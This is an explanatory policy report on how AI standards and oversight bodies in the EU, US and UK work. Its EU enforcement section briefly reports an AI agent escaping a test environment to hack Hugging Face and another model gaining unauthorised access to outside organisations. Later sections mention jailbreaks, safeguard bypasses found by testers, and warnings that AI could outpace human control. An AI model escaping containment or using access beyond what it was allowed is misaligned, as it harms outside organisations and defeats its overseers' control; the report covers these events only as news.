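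### What "human oversight" leaves open

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It does not specify how long a reviewer should spend on a case, or how to test whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes.

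Suppose a welfare agency screens 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system flags 800 of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, which is 4,950. About 86% of the people it flags are therefore honest. Spending ten minutes on each flagged claim would take about 960 hours, compared with 96 hours at one minute each. A human makes the final decision in both cases, but only the slower review is likely to clear many of the honest claimants. A standard could set a minimum review time, or require the agency to test its reviewers on claims already known to be honest or fraudulent.

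Accuracy is just as ambiguous. The system in this example is right about 95% of the claims, but a system that flagged nobody would be right about 99% and catch no fraud. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a standard has to say which errors count, how many are too many, and whether they may fall more heavily on one group. Statisticians can measure each kind of error, but they have no technical way to decide how many honest families an agency may wrongly accuse to catch one more fraudster.

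The two articles can also conflict, because the most accurate system may be one that people cannot effectively oversee. The Act leaves this question to standards that do not yet exist, according to *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, an essay in the online law and policy journal Just Security. The essay also cites the Dutch tax authority, whose risk-scoring algorithm led it to wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and argues that a published limit on errors would have forced a correction sooner. That is plausible only if someone outside the tax authority had checked the results against the limit.

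One draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), shows the level of detail involved. Its contents list has separate entries for the events a system should log for monitoring after sale and those it should log to help users watch how it runs. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the list covers the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the result. An inspector could use such logs to find out who approved a match, but not whether that person looked at it carefully.

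### Late standards, later duties

CEN and CENELEC missed an August 2025 deadline, partly because of a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI within an organisation. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, reports that large US technology companies wanted the two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, to use the standard for quality management. Other members objected that it covered an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. It also treated risk as risk to the organisation, not to people's health, safety and rights. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, but the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that the companies were stalling, but the investigation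 offers no proof.

The subject was also new to the committees. They had long experience with the safety of toys and machines, but no one had ever used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group can write faster, but it gives fewer people a say while the wording is easiest to change. Some national bodies, including the American one, objected. At a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen that November, the Commission pressed again for the "long-overdue standards",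 as the European trade union confederation reported in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

JTC 21's first standard for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, more than three years after the European Commission's request. It covers the quality management system of the company that provides the AI, including its documentation and its control of the development process, but it doesn't set the accuracy a hiring tool must reach. That makes it a useful start, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything". The Commission cited the standard in the *Official Journal* on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Its legal benefit is less clear than that of the standards still to come, because a later version of the Commission's request described the presumption of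 conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, and the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17.

The drafts on logging, risk management and cybersecurity were still unfinished in mid-2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, went out to the national bodies for comment in May. EN 18286 was cited at least eleven weeks after publication. If the others take as long, a standard published at the end of 2026 would gain legal effect around March 2027, leaving companies about nine months to adapt.

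The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had already postponed most of the high-risk duties. It took effect on 27 July, six days before they were due to apply, and moved them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed late standards, common specifications and guidance, along with member states that had not yet set up their enforcement authorities. Even after the new dates, companies do not have to meet the requirements for types of system that were already on the market unless they significantly change the design.

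A private committee's delay helped postpone a public law by 12 to 16 months. FERC did the opposite in 2007, when it approved grid standards it thought inadequate. The EU had no finished standards to approve, but it could have let the duties apply and left companies to prove compliance by their own methods. That would have been hardest on small firms without compliance departments. The danger in waiting is that companies that dislike the requirements benefit from slow drafting, just as some employers benefit from delays at OSHA. The Omnibus limits this danger by setting fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless legislators postpone them a second time.

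### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or employer. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to reconstruct the list by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added a few names from conference profiles and similar material. It found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (55% together). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among them.

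These figures are rough and rely mostly on what people wrote about themselves. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, and a later count cited by Hennessy and Mügge gives over 1,000. The group saw no reason to suspect bias in the sample, but consultants have a commercial motive to advertise their committee work, which could inflate their share. Still, the Commission acknowledged that industry had the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that JTC 21 clearly had more civil society experts than committees working on other safety laws.

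The committee's secretariat did not respond to the request for a list of members. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". He also acknowledged that standards tend to describe a process rather than an outcome, which can make an outcome harder to enforce.

National standards bodies cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join the body in each of them. This access matters more than the head count. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to have the same manager. On the Dutch national AI committee, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and on the British one only two of 89 came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national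 delegations, though a delegation's leader must present the position its national body has agreed. The EU pays four organisations to represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses, but these organisations have no vote.

The steel companies that packed the NFPA meeting in 1980 had to recruit new members, whereas a multinational can get several voices in JTC 21 by having several offices. The 2022 amendment, which reserved decisions for national bodies, does little to prevent this. But the large companies did not get the text they wanted in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which is evidence against outright capture. The quality of the remaining standards will be a better test of capture, once outsiders can compare them with the Act. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the development of the AI standards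 in September 2025, after a complainant questioned the committee's transparency and the make-up of its experts.

### How the Commission steers the standards bodies

The Commission, like companies, has power in this process. Once a standards body has accepted a request, the Commission is formally supposed to stay out of the body's internal decisions and the content of the standard, but Hennessy and Mügge found that it has many ways to influence both.

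Some of the Commission's influence over the standards bodies is legal. It writes the request for standards, negotiates the terms in advance, and can propose changes to the law that gives CEN, CENELEC and ETSI their special status. In the AI request, it left ETSI in a secondary role. Funding is another source of influence. EU and associated funding for ETSI fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023, but nobody has publicly explained why, so it may not have been a penalty. The Commission also attends meetings. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was involved in the AI standards "much more than usual", with several officials following the discussions. Two JTC 21 participants said that officials had spoken up when drafts departed from the Act.

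The Commission's strongest means of influencing the standards is its review before citation. Outside consultants usually do this review, and the Commission had used EY for earlier standards. But EY also has staff on JTC 21, and for AI the Commission decided to do the assessment itself. This removes a conflict of interest like the one at the British laboratory that tested cladding for its manufacturers. It also means that the Commission judges whether texts it tried to shape in the working groups are good enough.

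Hennessy and Mügge are more troubled by the October 2025 measures. They write that if the Commission's pressure lay behind them, this was "exceptional interference" that could damage the legitimacy of European standards. They do not establish that the pressure led to the measures. Their ten off-the-record interviews ended in March 2025, before the boards acted. They interviewed only people who were willing to talk, and they say that others cannot easily check their findings. There is better evidence that the Commission participates unusually closely, because the Commission has said so itself.

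Whether this is a problem depends on the kind of decision. Elected governments and the Parliament can hold the Commission to account for how it interprets fundamental rights, but they can't do that with a committee of engineers and company staff. In that respect, closer supervision is an improvement. But FERC publishes its reasons when it sends a standard back, while an official's comments in a confidential working group leave no public record. If the Commission wants a stricter limit on wrongful fraud accusations, it would be more accountable to issue a common specification in its own name.

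### Do companies set the standards by default?

The Just Security essay argues that while public bodies are late, the companies that sell AI systems set the standards themselves. A company that has to certify that its system is accurate and properly supervised must decide what those words mean and write its answer into its documentation. If a case reaches court and no other standard is available, the judges may measure the company against that document. The essay compares this with American employment law, where federal guidelines from 1978 explain how to test a hiring procedure for discrimination. Those guidelines dealt with paper-and-pencil tests, and neither Congress nor the agencies have written an equivalent for AI hiring tools, so employers come up with their own.

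This is a convincing account of how companies could fill the gap, but for the EU it is still largely a prediction. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so no court has had to decide whether a company's own definition satisfies them. Judges do not have to accept that definition, and according to the essay, a company's work might not survive review. The company bears that risk but has the advantage of writing its definition first. The argument will be much stronger if there are still no standards on accuracy and oversight in December 2027.

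The essay suggests a useful test for any standard that does arrive, which is whether a regulator can use it to measure a company against something other than the company's own choices. A requirement to "define and document an acceptable error rate" fails this test. A requirement to report wrongful accusations separately for each affected group, using a set method, partly passes. The essay also recommends that lawyers and engineers draft provisions together, because it attributes much of the vagueness to the distance between the two professions. Joint drafting would give the committees clearer instructions, but it would not change who has the staff to attend their meetings.

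### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025, their developers have had to publish information about training data and respect copyright, among other duties. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the dangers. The details are in a Code of Practice, which the Commission's AI Office organised without JTC 21.

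The AI Office appointed academics and other outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting of the Code. It received 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that model developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend, and called the process at least as friendly to industry as the standards committees. Its report came out six months before the Code was finished, so the group could not assess how much the workshops shaped the final text. The chairs were responsible for that text, whereas in JTC 21 a company's employee may edit the draft.

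The final Code appeared in July 2025, about two months late, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It took eight months from the first draft, much less time than any JTC 21 standard, partly because it has a weaker legal effect. Signing is voluntary, and the Omnibus confirms that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity. Developers can still rely on a code that has passed an official assessment to show that they meet their duties, but those who don't sign have to show it another way.

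The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the Office enough permanent experts, but it also adds to the Office's work, which now includes supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

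The AI Office used the powers quickly. On 24 August it sent model developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, described the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026)) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it facts that companies leave out of their replies.

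Serious incidents that summer had made the questions urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for more information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 11 September a Commission spokesman had said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

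*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts dispute how far these powers reach. One difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models that companies have put on the EU market, and these incidents happened during the companies' own tests. If the Act does not cover such tests, the Office could recall a model from customers but might have little power over an accident that happens before the model goes on sale.

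## How has the US AI institute's mandate changed?

The US AI institute, which is part of NIST, has had three names, but its formal powers have barely changed since 2023. It sees new models because companies have agreed to show them, and nobody has to act on its findings. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it has never been able to fine a developer for withholding information about a model. Its influence grew until the spring of 2026 and then shrank, as officials elsewhere in the government made the main decisions about advanced AI.

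### Access by agreement

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. No statute created the institute, so a later commerce secretary could rename it and change its duties without congressional approval.

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year it published the results of tests it had run with its British counterpart on one model from each company. The agreements did not require anyone to tell the public about the testing, and they left out other leading developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They remained in effect after President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back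 in office, because they were between NIST and the companies and did not depend on the order.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission. The current mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, keeps nearly all of the 2025 wording. The institute is the industry's main contact in government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and hidden influence, and represents the United States in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

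That last duty is in tension with the others, because people trust a laboratory that reports whatever it measures, and a foreign regulator may wonder whether this one's reports are meant to support its case for lighter rules abroad. The narrower list of risks is easier to defend, because a tester can check whether a model helps someone break into a computer much more reliably than whether it is safe in general.

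### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, and he lost the job four days after starting. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns and said Commerce had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed him once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Both accounts could be true if the department picked him and the White House objected. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes. Protests had saved Allen Astin's job in the AD-X2 affair of 1953, but Burns had not been in the job long enough to have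 staff who might resign in protest.

Chris Fall replaced him. On 5 May the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new mission. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

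The institute thus had access to five of the leading American developers, but very little money. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the year, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to a letter from members of the U.S. House (2026). CAISI received $10 million of that $55 million, or about half of one percent of NIST's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund to spend over two years. The British institute had almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff.

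Transformer, an AI news site, is sympathetic to the institute and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. It reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI. It also reports that in May the Commerce Department removed without explanation the section of its website describing the three new agreements.

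### The NSA decides which models count

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a system for examining advanced models and gave the NSA the central role in it. An earlier draft had asked companies to give the government 90 days with a model before release. Trump refused to sign that draft hours before the planned ceremony in May, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The final version asks for up to 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

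Under the order, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a group of agencies led by the NSA develops a classified benchmark that measures how useful a model is for hacking, and sets a threshold. The NSA's director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, then decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can then choose to give the government early access, and together they select "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, that will receive the model before the public does. The order states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

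NIST has a supporting role. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) lists it among the agencies that had to set up the classified process, while the Congressional Research Service lists it only under a related framework for companies to disclose their models. Under either account, neither NIST nor its institute decides which models are covered. The president gave that decision directly to the NSA, whereas in the Dual_EC_DRBG case NIST had the final say and deferred to the NSA.

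Keeping such a benchmark secret makes sense because its questions could show attackers what to try. But secrecy also means that companies cannot prepare for the test or dispute the result, and they may never learn the result, since the NSA shares its findings only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs a think tank called the Abundance Institute, said of companies' position, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Ropes & Gray adds that the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards, and that a voluntary system can become expected once most companies join. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, not biological or chemical weapons, which remain on CAISI's list.

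The agencies had until 1 August to produce the benchmark and the framework for early access. MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026) noted in early August that the deadline had passed. If the agencies finished the framework on time, they did not publish it, and companies outside the discussions could not tell what joining would involve.

### The halt to published assessments

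A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials reportedly acted out of concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

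Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

The halt was partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The same month it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the British institute of another Chinese model. The GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't read like propaganda, because it found that the model may be more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese models of its type. It also compared American and Chinese capabilities, which gave readers some information about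 American models. But both reports focused on foreign rivals' products, and outsiders could no longer see American models assessed in the same detail.

CAISI has reportedly narrowed even what it publishes about Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to test them for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results where appropriate. In August 2026, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China wrote to Lutnick about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing those findings, and asked him to justify the change (Khanna, 2026).

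### Eighteen days in June

The dispute over two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, is the clearest evidence of how little influence CAISI had. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. According to a letter from five Democratic senators (2026), the department let a defined set of partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The senators say the government first cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards).

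Commerce's export rules let it send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells that company alone that it needs a licence for certain exports. Four members of the U.S. House (2026), two from each party, understood that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence uses. They asked whether the department had followed the public notice procedure that Congress requires for controls on emerging technologies, whether rival models had the same capability, and who had done the technical evaluation.

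CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department and should have been an obvious source for that evaluation. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that officials briefed Fall on the model's capabilities, but that CAISI's findings seem to have had little effect. Politico named Cairncross, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the officials who took part in the first discussions. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed Commerce to restore access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) says that Wiles did not normally handle AI policy and that Bessent and Cairncross clashed.

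This account depends heavily on anonymous officials, who may have reasons to play down a rival office. A confidential briefing can also affect a decision without leaving a public trace. But other evidence supports the account. When OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, after talks with the administration, CAISI again had only a marginal part. In their published safety documents for these models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

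The senators argued that the secrecy was harmful. Customers who cannot predict when Washington will switch off a model may turn to Chinese ones, and one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order. A published assessment would have given Anthropic something specific to fix or dispute, though it would not have settled whether the controls were justified. The senators asked the administration which agencies evaluate models and which officials make the decisions, listing CAISI, NIST and the NSA among the possibilities.

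Fall resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head of the institute while continuing to run NIST.

### The accord and the White House

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on AI safety at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not take part. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump has called the accord morally binding, which implies that courts cannot enforce it.

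The president signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the government's official term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI therefore became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its duties stayed the same.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now oversees the accord. Its three vice chairs include Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, who is to build a system for companies to report security breaches and other problems. The head of NIST is not one of its leaders. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers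 but discussed no new rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Clayton may also let the industry create its own regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The body could write voluntary standards without further legal authority. To make them binding, Congress would also have to give a public agency the power to overrule the body.

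In November the Associated Press reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared the White House would alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money.

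Both sides have a point, but the White House had influenced the institute's work well before this arrangement. Its national cyber director had helped stop the reports in June, and Burns had reportedly lost his job because of its objections. An informal line adds uncertainty about who is responsible. If a White House official asks an acting director to soften a finding, there may be no public record of the request, as with the Commission's comments in the European working groups.

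### Companies write their own minimum standards

The accord set no dates, but the White House announced deadlines on 3 December after a meeting with the task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. These controls are meant, among other things, to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

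Each company will write its own standards, so there may be six different minimums, and no public body has to approve them. The companies that vote on grid standards at least have to agree on one text and get FERC's approval. Each AI company will also choose and pay its own auditor, as the cladding manufacturers did with BRE. The auditors have no set deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). In November, the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would check on the companies.

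One advantage of the arrangement is speed. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have written controls four months after signing the accord, whereas the European committee took more than three years to publish its first standard for the AI Act. A company's engineers also know their own systems better than any outside committee does. The companies' standards, if published, could be a useful first draft of a common standard. CAISI's mission already includes helping industry write voluntary standards.

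### A voluntary framework in state law

NIST's most influential AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, is older than the institute and came from another part of the agency. Congress told NIST to write it, and NIST published it in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. The framework groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A company with a hiring tool, for example, would put someone in charge of it, work out whom it could harm, test how often it wrongly rejects applicants from different groups, and decide whether to fix, restrict or withdraw it. The framework sets no pass marks and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. In 2024 NIST added a companion document, called a profile, for generative AI.

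States have given this material legal weight by citing it in their laws. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk management programme. It named the latest version of the NIST framework as one of the texts for judging whether a programme was reasonable. Legislators postponed the Act before it took effect.

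Texas has made compliance with NIST guidance part of a legal defence. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company can't fix. A company isn't liable if it finds the problem through its own review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Texas doesn't require anyone to follow the NIST profile, but the defence gives companies' lawyers a reason to recommend it.

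This route resembles the European presumption of conformity, except that nobody in Texas checks the text before it takes effect. The phrase "most recent version" means that NIST can change a Texas legal defence by issuing a new edition, and the AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Risk Management Framework. State courts sometimes object when a legislature adopts future versions of someone else's document, but the objection is weaker here because the document only offers companies a defence and they can use a different framework.

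It will also be hard to tell whether a company "substantially complies" with a document that lets it choose its own level of risk. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has the same weakness. A court could accept good records of meetings and tests as compliance even if the tests showed a high error rate.

The federal government may block this route. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and one federal proposal to strengthen the institute would also suspend many of those laws.

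### Bills that would give the institute a legal basis

The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest of the proposals to put the institute into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Transformer explains that House rules stop a bill from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling, then $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire. Congress would have to appropriate the authorised money each year, and in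 November the Associated Press still gave the institute's allocation as $10 million.

The Act would mostly write the institute's current work into law. A Commerce Secretary could then no longer abolish the office or rewrite its basic duties by announcement, and technical staff might be more willing to join. The Act would not give the institute power over companies, and it probably would not protect a director from dismissal, given the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on the president's control of federal agencies.

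The bill also orders a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST. Some members of the committee have discussed sending it to another department, such as Energy, State or Defense. The argument for this is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing whether companies' products are dangerous. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and long experience of national security work. But moving the institute to a security department would probably make publishing even harder, and the institute would lose daily contact with NIST's measurement scientists.

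A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would change the institute's role more. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released it for discussion in June. It would authorise $100 million, move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and supervise private organisations that audit AI models. Leading developers would have to use a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow its recommendations. The institute could withhold a licence from an auditor that was too close to its clients, a power nobody has under the White House accord.

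The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Most Democrats found that provision too broad, and Transformer judged in July that it had almost ended the draft's chances in this Congress, although members might revive parts of the draft after the November elections. Depending on its final wording, the provision could suspend laws like the one in Texas. NIST's framework would then lose its legal weight there just as the institute gained a legal basis.

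The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee vote in late August. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the vote in September and, after the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, hoped to add requirements on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, four weeks before the companies' own minimum standards are due. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed before this Congress ends.

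## How do other countries' AI bodies turn technical work into rules?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has much more money than its American counterpart, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), but no more legal power over companies. China's standards committee, TC260, has more effect on product launches than either, because the internet regulator expects companies to meet the committee's requirements before they file a new service. South Korea's institute has a basis in law, while Japan relies on guidance. The bodies also differ in their access to models, their duty or freedom to publish, and their influence over model releases.

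### Britain's institute and the companies it tests

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for the state to test AI models. Developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and some tests required sensitive national security knowledge that only governments have. No statute created the institute, which took its present name in 2025. It belonged to the technology department until Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the department in 2026. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers admitted in September that parts of the department had still not been reassigned.

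Even before the autumn Budget, AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said AISI had over a hundred technical experts. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then promised another £120 million, partly to develop technical standards.

Developers voluntarily give AISI access to their models. The institute's testers look for dangerous abilities and for ways around a model's safeguards, then tell the developer what they found. The developer decides what to fix and what to report in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model. The public therefore learns about the institute's findings partly from documents that the tested companies write.

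In June 2026 members of the House of Lords questioned this arrangement. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch. One peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The peer asked for a power to delay such launches. The minister did not dispute the account, but said the government had advised companies and regulators on the risks and existing regulators were best placed to manage them. The exchange does not make clear whether Anthropic had fixed the flaws before the launch.

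The AI Security Institute (AISI) can also publish under its own name. It reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These reports give readers a comparison between Chinese and Western models that no developer controls.

Evaluators who need a company's permission may have less freedom. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The transcript (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*) does not name the evaluator, and Burnham answered only in general terms. AISI has public money, which puts it in a better position than the British laboratory that tested cladding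 for manufacturers, but it still needs the companies' goodwill to see a model early.

### How the findings reach ministers

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that they believed AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain". They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

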